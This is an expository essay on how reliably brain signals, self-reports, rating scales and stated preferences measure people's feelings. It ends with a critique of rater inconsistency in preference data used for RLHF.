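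The researchers checked whether the decoder was just detecting a finger about to move. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press and declined after that. Leaving out the electrodes over the movement areas lowered accuracy the least, while leaving out the frontal ones lowered it to 75.88%. These results make finger movement an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out facial muscle activity. The frowning muscle lies close to the frontal electrodes, and its activity can leak into the recording. Zhang and colleagues describe no step for removing it, so the decoder could partly be detecting slight frowns.

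The 80.68% applies only to clear cases. Zhang and colleagues discarded every trial in which the volunteer's two ratings disagreed, on the grounds that an undecided person does not produce the brain response the decoder needs. That is a sensible way to find out whether a signal exists, but it makes the figure a poor guide to everyday use, where people are often undecided. The researchers do not report how many trials they dropped for this reason. They kept at most 100 of each person's 130 trials, and some of the rest went to balance the two classes. If all 30 missing trials were inconsistent, and the decoder could only guess at them, its accuracy over the full 130 would be about 74%:

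(100 × 0.8068 + 30 × 0.50) / 130 ≈ 0.74

The true reduction could be much smaller. But better electrodes would not solve the problem, because there is no right answer to decode when a person says "Satisfied" and then "Unsatisfied" about the same picture.

The study also doesn't report how well the decoder works on people whose EEG it wasn't trained on. The decoder did clearly better than chance for all ten volunteers, but the researchers acknowledge that performance without calibration for each person is "still limited". Calibration is especially difficult for the patients they want to help. The decoder learned from button presses, so patients who can't press a button would need another way to answer yes or no, such as an eye movement, to provide the training labels. Patients who can do this could answer the same way when judging the images, without a decoder, although a working decoder might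 be less tiring.

It is also unclear how far "satisfied" in this experiment reflects a preference. Many of the prompts tested accuracy, such as one asking for seven ice cubes and three coins. A viewer who counts six ice cubes notices a mistake, and the brain responds to mistakes whether or not the person minds them. The researchers chose their analysis partly with such error signals in mind. Some prompts did involve taste, but there are no separate results for these, so the decoder may mostly detect that a picture doesn't match its description.

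### Does the EEG make the images better?

Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to control an image generator. The generator draws an image, and the decoder uses the viewer's EEG to estimate the probability that the viewer is satisfied. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, a second AI model compares the image with the original request and rewrites the prompt to fix what is wrong, and the generator tries again, up to five times. The EEG provides only a yes or no, without indicating what the viewer would change.

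Five people rated the results by hand, and the share of satisfactory images rose for all seven generators tested, including from 39% to 80% for Qwen-image-plus and from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o Image. But these figures compare the first image with the last one. The second model may simply have improved the prompts, in which case rewriting them the same number of times without EEG would have worked as well. Or the decoder may have helped to pick out the good images. Even if Qwen's later attempts were no better than its first, about 72% of the images accepted by a decoder that is right 80% of the time would be satisfactory. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over successive rounds shows the value of the EEG signal, but a model that corrects one more mistake in each round would produce the same improvement. The experiment needed a control group whose images went through the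 same revisions without EEG.

The signal also becomes less useful as the images get better. The decoder's test set had equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images. Suppose it is right 80% of the time about both kinds, and 950 of 1,000 images satisfy the viewer. It would flag 40 of the 50 unsatisfying images but also 190 satisfying ones, so more than four out of five requests for a new image would be mistakes.

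### Predicting choices nobody has made

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, but they cannot do this for choices people have never faced. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, asked whether brain activity could provide the missing evidence. They recorded people's brain responses to items when no decision was being made, built models relating those responses to actual choices, and used the models to predict other choices that had not been used to build them. They judged the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach was feasible.

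Smith and colleagues' test was stricter than the EEG study's in one respect, because they predicted choices for new items and for new groups of people. But a group's choices are easier to predict than one person's, since individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used brain activity to predict which of two food packages individuals would choose, with up to 61.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. One of the two most predictive brain areas handles vision, so the prediction may have rested partly on how the packages looked.

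Smith and colleagues checked their models against choices, so the models measure decision utility. If a shopper buys crisps every evening and wishes afterwards that he hadn't, a model that predicts the purchase is still correct. Such a model could help estimate demand for a product not yet on sale, but it provides no independent evidence that the product would be good for the buyer.

### From an active region to a state of mind

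Reports on brain scans often infer an emotion from activity in a brain region, without using a decoder. If earlier studies have linked the region to fear or reward, the writer concludes that the person was afraid or pleased. This is a reverse inference, like inferring an emotion from a facial expression. A 2025 primer, *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, explains the problem with the example of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate it, but learning, surprise and attention do too, so an active amygdala does not establish that someone is afraid.

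For years, researchers misread activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Early experiments linked it to mental conflict, and many papers then treated its activity as a sign of conflict. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study, later work found that effort activates the same area even when there is no conflict. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* adds that the area also responds to gaining and losing rewards. If it becomes active when a shopper looks at a price tag, a marketer can't tell from that activity whether the shopper feels conflicted or has noticed a good price.

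As with a scowl, the inference is weaker the more often the sign appears without the feeling. Activity in a brain region that was rarely active except in fear would be good evidence of fear, and *When fixing problems kills personal development* rejects the view that every reverse inference is invalid. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes a way to make better reverse inferences by combining many experiments and training decoders to find the activity that separates one mental process from others. Researchers can then estimate how selective a region is instead of guessing. But an experiment that uses a frightening task records which task people did, and researchers still have to establish that they were frightened.

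### Why a decoder inherits the errors in its labels

Researchers generally establish what a person feels or prefers by asking. The button presses in the EEG study were also self-reports, so a decoder that matched every one of them would reproduce only what the volunteers had reported about the pictures.

Random errors in the reports do little lasting harm. If volunteers occasionally press the wrong button by accident, the slips have no consistent connection with their brain activity, so a decoder with enough data can still learn the underlying pattern and even become more accurate than any single press. Systematic errors are worse because the decoder learns them, just as a face classifier learns its raters' biases. If people who feel mild discomfort regularly say they are fine, the decoder will learn to label mild discomfort as "fine". If it ever detected discomfort that a volunteer had denied,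 a test against self-reports would count that as a failure.

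## How accurate are people's reports of their own feelings?

Researchers' methods for asking people about their feelings differ in how much people have to remember. In experience sampling, a phone or beeper goes off at unpredictable times and people record how they feel at that moment. In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as the commute or dinner, and rate how they felt during each one. This doesn't interrupt people but takes a while, so *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being* (Miret, Caballero and colleagues, 2012) tested a shorter version, designed for large surveys, on 1,560 adults in Jodhpur, India.

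People answering life-satisfaction questions judge their life as a whole. In the Gallup World Poll, for example, they place themselves on an imaginary ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Their answers may differ a lot from how pleasant their days are. A new father who is tired and irritable most of the day may still put himself at 9.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

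Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. They asked about life satisfaction and used a diary to work out each woman's net affect, her positive feelings minus her negative ones, weighted by how long they lasted. The two measurements of net affect correlated at .64 and the two of life satisfaction at .59. Net affect had the higher correlation even though one day can easily go worse than another, while a life rarely changes much in two weeks. A likely reason is that net affect combines ratings of many episodes, so careless answers partly cancel out.

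Asking more questions also seems to make reports of life satisfaction more reliable. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, a five-question scale had a retest correlation of about .80, compared with about .67 for single questions, with surveys an average of 27 days apart. A handbook review, *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes the reliability and validity of such measures as "generally quite good".

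As with facial expressions, the measures are better for comparing large groups than for judging one person. Random errors weaken correlations by a predictable amount. If life satisfaction truly correlated with income at .30, and income were measured without error, a satisfaction measure with a reliability of .59 would produce a correlation of about .23 (.30 × √.59). On a 0-to-10 question where people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same reliability implies a typical error of about 1.3 points for one person (2 × √(1 − .59)), so a drop from 7 to 6 may be only measurement error. These calculations treat every change between interviews as error, though some of the women's lives must have changed.

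### Feelings summed over time

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out how to get from momentary ratings to the amount of pleasure or discomfort in a whole episode. They define the total experienced utility of an episode as valence summed over time:

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the person's rating at time t, where 0 is neutral, and v converts ratings into amounts of pleasantness or unpleasantness. If the steps of the rating scale are equal, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big a change as going from 7 to 8, one can leave out v and add up the ratings.

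The formula follows from three assumptions. Adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its total the same. Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total. Swapping part of an episode for a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. The last assumption looks doubtful, because a strenuous walk is more enjoyable after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the walker's tiredness should already affect her rating of the walk. The formula also gives a bad week followed by a good one the same total as the good week followed by the bad one, which may bother some people. The theory is meant only for cases where someone has already decided that pleasantness is the right thing to judge by.

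### What people remember

People's choices can fail to reflect what they experienced. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. People with normal memories make a milder version of this mistake, because they largely ignore how long an episode lasted when they look back on it. Their overall rating tends to be close to the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and at the end. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule.

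For example, a patient might rate the discomfort of each minute of a three-minute procedure as 2, 5 and 8, which sums to 15. If the procedure continues for another minute at 4, the sum rises to 19, so the patient has suffered more. But the average of the highest and final ratings falls from 8 to 6, so the patient will tend to remember the longer procedure as less bad.

Kahneman and three colleagues tested this in 1993 by having 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water. A short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. A long trial added 30 seconds, during which the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. When people chose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the long one. Of the 21 people whose discomfort fell noticeably during the extra 30 seconds, 17 picked it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new people who did not rate their pain during the trials,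 65% picked the long one.

The participants in the water experiment seem to have compared their memories of the two trials and picked the one they disliked less. Other explanations fit the results poorly. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer. They weren't seeking pain, since all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could, and none described the last 30 seconds as pleasant. When researchers showed people hypothetical records of a long and a short trial side by side, almost everyone picked the short one.

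The pattern also appears in medicine. At a Toronto hospital, patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, rated their discomfort every minute. Their later ratings of the procedure correlated at .67 with the average of peak and end discomfort but at only .03 with duration, although the procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length. In a second study of 682 patients, doctors left the tube in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than the moments just before it. The patients given the extra minute, who did not know about the change, rated the whole procedure as significantly less unpleasant.

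All these episodes were short, people went through them passively, and none mixed pleasure with pain. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not hold in other kinds of episodes, and people may well remember a year in a job differently. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a single overall rating as a measure of how an episode felt, including the rating a chatbot requests at the end of a conversation.

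The longer procedure in the example clearly involved more discomfort, because it contained everything in the shorter one and then added some. Most comparisons are harder, because the answer depends on how far apart the steps of the rating scale really are. Suppose one episode is rated 6, 6 and 4, and another 2, 5 and 8. The ratings sum to 16 and 15, which makes the first episode slightly worse. But if discomfort grows with the square of the rating, the totals are 88 and 93, and the second episode is worse.

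### Can stretching the scale reverse a result?

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that we cannot reliably compare happiness between groups when we know only the order of the answers on a scale and not the distances between them. If everyone in one town answers 6 out of 10, while in another town half the people answer 3 and half answer 8, the first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But the people who answer 8 might be far happier than those who answer 6. If an 8 belongs at 11 on an evenly spaced scale, the second town's average is 7. This reverses the ranking of the towns without changing the order of individuals, and we cannot tell from the answers alone which spacing is right.

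Many surveys offer only three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who choose the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Without further assumptions, researchers can be sure which of two groups is happier on average only in extreme cases. Among other things, nobody in the happier group can have chosen the lowest answer, and nobody in the less happy group can have chosen the highest.

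Economists therefore often assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. This does not settle the ranking either, unless the curves are exactly equally wide. For a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Bond and Lang consider a stretch of strength c that turns the group's average into

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

A stronger stretch gives the spread more influence on the comparison. A group with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 ranks below a group with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2 once c, the strength of the stretch, exceeds about 0.45. At that value, happiness in the first group is much less skewed than incomes in the United States, which would correspond to a c of about 1.3.

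Bond and Lang (2018) looked for stretches of the happiness scale that would reverse nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. Some findings were much easier to reverse than others. In the United States between 1973 and 2006, for instance, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, but people's answers also became less spread out. If differences among unhappy people count for more than the scale suggests, the slight fall becomes a slight rise. A stretch of strength 0.68 is enough to produce the rise, but making it statistically significant at the 5% level requires a stretch more than three times as strong.

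Many economists had stopped worrying about whether to treat answers as quantities or as ranks, because both kinds of method gave much the same results. Fabian et al. (2024) point out that in most applications the two kinds of method rely on closely related assumptions. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that those assumptions are right.

### How evenly do people use the scale?

Bond and Lang's argument is strongest if every way of stretching the response scale is equally plausible. *A Happy Probability* (2024) objects that the choice between a mere ranking and an exact quantity is too narrow, and that researchers should ask how close the steps between people's answers are to equal.

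Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's satisfaction ratings predicted what they did next. Using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, they compared each person's satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year with whether the person had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a model using a single satisfaction rating predicted the action better than one using a set of facts such as income, education and marital status. Many of the margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variation. Still, it is impressive that one number with no objective scale could predict about as well as all those facts. In most cases, the chance of the action also fell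 in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose.

The straight line suggests that the steps on the scale are roughly equal, but two curves that cancel out could also produce it. Steps near the top of the scale might stand for larger differences in feeling, while each further difference has less effect on whether people quit. It would be an odd coincidence for the curves to cancel out across several kinds of action and three countries, but the data can't rule it out.

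A report that predicts what people do may still be inaccurate about how they felt. In the cold-water experiment, people acted on memories that were wrong about which trial had involved more discomfort. A satisfaction rating could likewise predict who will leave a job because it captures the judgement people act on, even if that judgement poorly summarises how their working days felt.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) studied the spacing between answers more directly, through several experiments on how people interpret response scales. They found that many people use the scales evenly or almost evenly and that extreme unevenness is rare. Their measure of unevenness runs from 0, when the gaps between answers are equal, to 1, when all of the difference lies between two neighbouring answers. A four-answer scale with one gap twice as wide as each of the other two would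 score 0.25.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 economics papers on well-being, with more than 28,000 estimates, to find the least stretching of the response scale that would reverse the sign of each estimate. About 25% changed sign under stretching that the experiments make plausible, and about 60% did when any amount of stretching was allowed. This is a serious problem for the field, but a smaller one than Bond and Lang's argument implies, partly because their argument also allows for hidden differences among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked separately whether such differences affect the results by asking about life satisfaction on both a coarse and a continuous scale, and the two scales gave nearly identical results.

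About 95% of the estimates that were originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level, however much the researchers stretched the scale. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. Even mild stretching substantially changed estimates of how much extra income would make up for losing a job. Satisfaction data are therefore better evidence that unemployment hurts people than of how much money would compensate them.

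### Does one person's 7 mean the same as another's?

Even if everyone used equal steps on a rating scale, one person's 70 out of 100 might mean the same as another's 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested for this by asking 3,358 online workers to rate their own well-being and to answer calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. One such question asked how dark a circle was from 0 to 100. People who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions tended to rate their well-being higher, and people who used a wider range of numbers on the calibration questions tended to do the same when rating their well-being.

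Two numbers, a shift up or down and a stretch, describe each person's answering habit well. Someone with a shift of 10 and a stretch of 0.8 answers 66 where the average person answers 70 (10 + 0.8 × 70), and 34 where the average person answers 30. When the researchers retested people, typically after seven weeks, about half of the variation in shift and nearly 90% of the variation in stretch had persisted. These lasting differences in how people answer count as reliability in a retest correlation.

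Adjusting for scale habits barely changed which demographic groups were more satisfied with their lives, but it changed several results for anxiety. It mattered most for inequality, as the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half once Benjamin and colleagues removed both scale habits and random response errors. The sample was not representative, and ratings of circles cannot reveal habits that people have only when judging their lives. The researchers estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is general, so the adjustment corrects only part of the problem.

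Some people also use only a few round numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10, to rate their life satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. This habit has led researchers to underestimate how much money improves life satisfaction, and it helps explain why education has often seemed to have little effect on it, or even to lower it. Life-satisfaction scores are therefore not directly comparable between more and less educated people, though governments often want to compare these groups.

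### Can people be wrong about what they feel right now?

People may misjudge what they are feeling now, as well as misremember it or have trouble putting a number on it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues this in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). He describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He reflects and sincerely denies it, but he thinks he is wrong, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He argues that people also make large mistakes about other current experiences. For example, many believe they see a wide area in sharp detail until they try to identify a playing card at the edge of their vision.

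Daniel Haybron's *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007) focuses on background moods, such as low-level anxiety or stress. People can get used to these and stop noticing them, much as they stop noticing a refrigerator's hum until it switches off. If he is right, someone could be tense for months and honestly report feeling fine.

The case of the dishes is weaker evidence against people's reports of their feelings than it looks. Being angry can mean being ready to snap at someone, without any strong feeling. If Schwitzgebel was ready to snap but felt nothing unpleasant, he was wrong to deny being angry but right about how he felt, and a hedonist would care mainly about the feeling. His wife also knows him and the history of the dishes, so she has much better grounds for correcting him than strangers or software that see only his face.

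Haybron's cases are harder to dismiss, but they are also hard to count. The relief when a hum stops may show that the hum was unpleasant all along, or the silence may be pleasant only by contrast. If a man relaxes on the first day of his holiday and concludes that he has been tense since spring, his conclusion is another self-report, and it relies on memory. Such cases make it plausible that people overlook some feelings, but they don't show how often this happens.

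How accurately people report their feelings depends partly on what they are asked. A person may know that she is enjoying herself without being able to say whether she feels the joy in her chest or her head. Schwitzgebel accepts that people may rarely be wrong about vivid pain, but he thinks such easy cases are unrepresentative. Most surveys ask only roughly how good or bad people feel. That should be one of the easier questions to answer when the feeling is strong, but it is harder when the feeling is mild, long-lasting and has no obvious cause.

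The usual checks would not detect these mistakes. Someone who overlooks her anxiety today will probably overlook it in two weeks, so her answers will look reliable. The job satisfaction she reports may also predict whether she quits, even if it leaves out part of how she feels. Comparisons between groups would still be accurate if everyone overlooked about the same amount of discomfort. But if, for instance, people living beside a motorway had got used to a constant strain that people elsewhere did not have, a survey could find the two groups equally happy even though those beside the motorway felt worse.

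An honest report of feeling awful deserves more trust than an honest report of feeling fine, because severe distress is hard to overlook, while a person who has been slightly anxious for months may sincerely say she is fine.

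## Do stated preferences express something people already hold?

A woman answering a survey about her mood has a mood to report, even if she overlooks part of it, but she may have no preference between two chatbot replies until a developer asks for one. She will usually answer anyway, and her answer looks the same in the data as a long-held preference. RLHF depends on such answers because the reward model is trained to predict them.

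### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is a rating, where people give each option a number or stars, or react with an emoji. Ratings can show how much someone likes an option, but, as with well-being, people use the numbers differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

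In a pairwise comparison, a rater only picks the better of two options, so it doesn't matter whether they are a harsh marker. When experts in the same study compared pairs, their rankings matched the group's consensus more closely (correlations of .78 to .92) than when they gave scores (.71 to .87). But a simple comparison doesn't record how strong the preference is. If one rater finds reply A slightly better written and another thinks reply B could kill someone, each contributes one vote for A.

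In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, such as train tickets with different prices and journey times. Researchers use many of these choices to work out how much weight people give each feature. If saving ten minutes raises a ticket's score by 0.4 and each extra euro lowers it by 0.1, people treat ten minutes as worth about €4.

Researchers can also ask directly how much someone would pay. Money is a convenient common unit, though a student who offers €5 may want the thing more than a banker who offers €50. Economists have often found that people offer more when the payment is hypothetical than when it is real. A man who says he would give €20 to protect a wetland may only be expressing approval of wetlands, since he doesn't have to weigh the €20 against dinner until someone actually asks him for the money. He may care about wetlands, but the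 €20 is a poor measure of how much. Paid raters have just as little at stake when they judge a chatbot's advice.

### From choices to scores

Developers often turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Each option has a score s, and the chance that people choose A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. Turning the formula around gives the score gap when a share p of people choose A:

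s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If everyone who rates a pair has a view and 75% choose A, the gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10. If instead 40% of the raters have no view and answer at random, while the other 60% split as before, the share choosing A falls to 65% (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.50) and the gap falls to about 0.62. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

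If those 40% always pick the first option, and A always comes first, the share rises to 85% and the gap to 1.73. This makes A look much more popular than it is among people with a view. If B always came first, only 45% would choose A, and the model would rank B higher. Showing each option first half the time brings the share back to 65%. Randomizing the order turns the bias into noise, but it doesn't recover the original 75%.

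The 65% could have come about in several ways. Everyone might have a view, with 65% preferring A, or 40% of the raters might be guessing. Every rater might also lean slightly towards A and choose it 65% of the time. Economists call this an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that fit the observations equally well. To start to tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask the same people again.

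### Answers without opinions

In a 1964 study of American voters, the political scientist Philip Converse examined the answers of people who were asked the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, when coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. People's first and second answers were equally good predictors of their third. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have been the better predictor.

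Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions on an issue and most of the others answered more or less at random. He called such answers non-attitudes. On whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, he estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

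Other political scientists attribute unstable survey answers to the questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argue that answers to single questions contain a lot of measurement error, and that averaging many questions on the same broad issue reveals much more stable preferences. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) reply that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and estimate that only about 20% to 40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

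Both sides could be partly right, because a voter can reliably favour smaller government and still have no settled view on a particular housing bill. Similarly, a rater might consistently like cautious replies but have no view about which of two cautious replies is better. Averaging over many comparisons would reveal the rater's general taste, but not a preference between those two replies, because the rater has none.

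### Preferences made while answering

People can have relevant values without having already ranked their options. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between bets and, separately, to put a price on each one. Many chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize but put a higher price on a bet with a small chance of a large prize.

Such preference reversals can cost people money. Suppose a woman values the long shot at $20 and the safer bet at $8, but would choose the safer bet if offered both. A trader could sell her the long shot for $20, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $8, leaving her $12 poorer with no bet. Reversals also mean that the same people's ratings and comparisons can rank two replies in opposite orders, and a developer has no obvious way to decide which order is right.

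The wording of a question also affects the preferences people state. People react differently to an operation with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) reports a survey in which 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, but only 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. These two phrases are less clearly equivalent, because a "path" suggests conditions that immigrants must meet, while "amnesty" suggests forgiving them outright. Some respondents may have had a stable view and understood the two questions as proposing different policies.

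In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often build a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may focus on the size of the prize when they price a bet in dollars, but on the chance of winning when they choose between bets.

Constructed preferences can still be informative. A patient choosing between two treatments for the first time has to work out what she prefers. After an hour's thought, her answer may reflect her values well, though getting what she prefers may not make her life better. Constructed preferences pose a problem for RLHF because a reward model applies what it learned from one set of questions to new ones. If different wording of the request would have reversed a rater's judgement, the model may learn to respond to the wording.

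### How often people contradict themselves

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) report evidence from 59 surveys that about a quarter of people give a different answer when a survey asks them the same question twice. A trade-press article on the study, PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, puts the average at 23.0% when the question is repeated in the same survey after a few unrelated questions. If each person had a usual answer and everyone gave theirs with the same probability, a 23% flip rate would put that probability at about 87% (2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0.23).

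Jenke and King do not think the flips happen because people lack preferences or because the questions are bad. In four experiments, rewriting flawed questions made no statistically significant difference, according to PPC Land. But close to 50% of answers flipped when people had two seconds to respond, compared with 26% when they had six. People who said they were very preoccupied with other matters were 13 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves.

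The researchers attribute much of the remaining instability to randomness in human decision-making. In one experiment, they told people that there was a three-in-four chance that Candidate A was better for them, and asked them to choose between A and B in four elections. Choosing A every time was the best strategy, but 45% of people did not do it. This doesn't quite establish randomness, since some people may have chosen B deliberately, in the mistaken belief that B ought to win about one election in four.

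There is less evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some pairs of replies a second time after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" judgements to test their models. The percentages are rough because so few people took part, but it makes sense that clear preferences would last longer than slight ones.

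Even a precise figure of 68% wouldn't establish how the raters were choosing. If they chose one reply or the other every time, everyone might have a preferred reply and pick it 80% of the time (0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68). Or people might have a perfectly stable preference in 36% of comparisons and flip a coin in the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.68). A third session wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that all three answers will match 52% of the time. With a fourth session, the first predicts that all four answers will match 41% of the time and the second predicts 44%, but it would take a couple of thousand repeated comparisons to tell these apart. Repeating questions can therefore show that answers are unstable much more easily than it can show why.

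Some judgements are far more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. But the raters agreed only modestly with each other, scoring .373 for overall similarity on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Similarity judgements may also be easier to repeat than preferences.

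Disagreement between raters is weak evidence that they lack stable views. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers think much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous cases, but experts with firm and opposite tastes could produce the same agreement rate. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to have the same experts judge some pairs twice.

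### Conflicting ratings in two AI data sets

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers have worked hard to combine people's answers without first checking whether those answers are preferences. They looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two public data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 chatbot prompts was, from 0 to 100.

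Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items that had similar meanings and had been rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings were at least 15 points apart. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Many of these differences could be reasonable. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its 8th-graders. Raters gave the first an average of 28 and the second an average of 51. According to the paper's appendix, 106 of the 673 observations were differences of more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. The 35.7% therefore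 includes many raters who had noticed a real difference.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Differences of more than 30 points were common for the reactor prompts (24%) and for two prompts about finding weaknesses in software (22%), but rare for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%). A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone else might see a difference between the reactor requests.

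The PRISM figure has a similar problem. Of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, 70 had different replies, so the raters may have had a reason to score them differently. But in an appendix that uses a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, the rate is about 55%. The 19.9% therefore depends a lot on which pairs the researchers count.

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which a person had scored exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these into four categories.

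| Category | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: depends on what comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
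| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these pairs because the scores conflicted, so we can't tell from them how many repeated ratings agreed, or conclude that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sample is also very small, with 44 pairs of ratings, three of which may come from the person who scored the greeting three times.

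The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge. They called conflicting scores a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another, and a constructed preference if they could see arguments for both. They classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. The method made that result almost certain, since the kind of content was one of their criteria. Conflicting scores caused by a rater carelessly moving a slider would count as a non-attitude if the reply was a greeting, but as a measurement artifact if the reply was obviously broken.

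### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgement of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. If this is right, unstable answers can change what a safety model learns to refuse.

For the filter, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores and counted people with a low ratio as consistent. The filter did not use repeated ratings. The consistent people rated prompts as more harmful by 13.2 points on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive.

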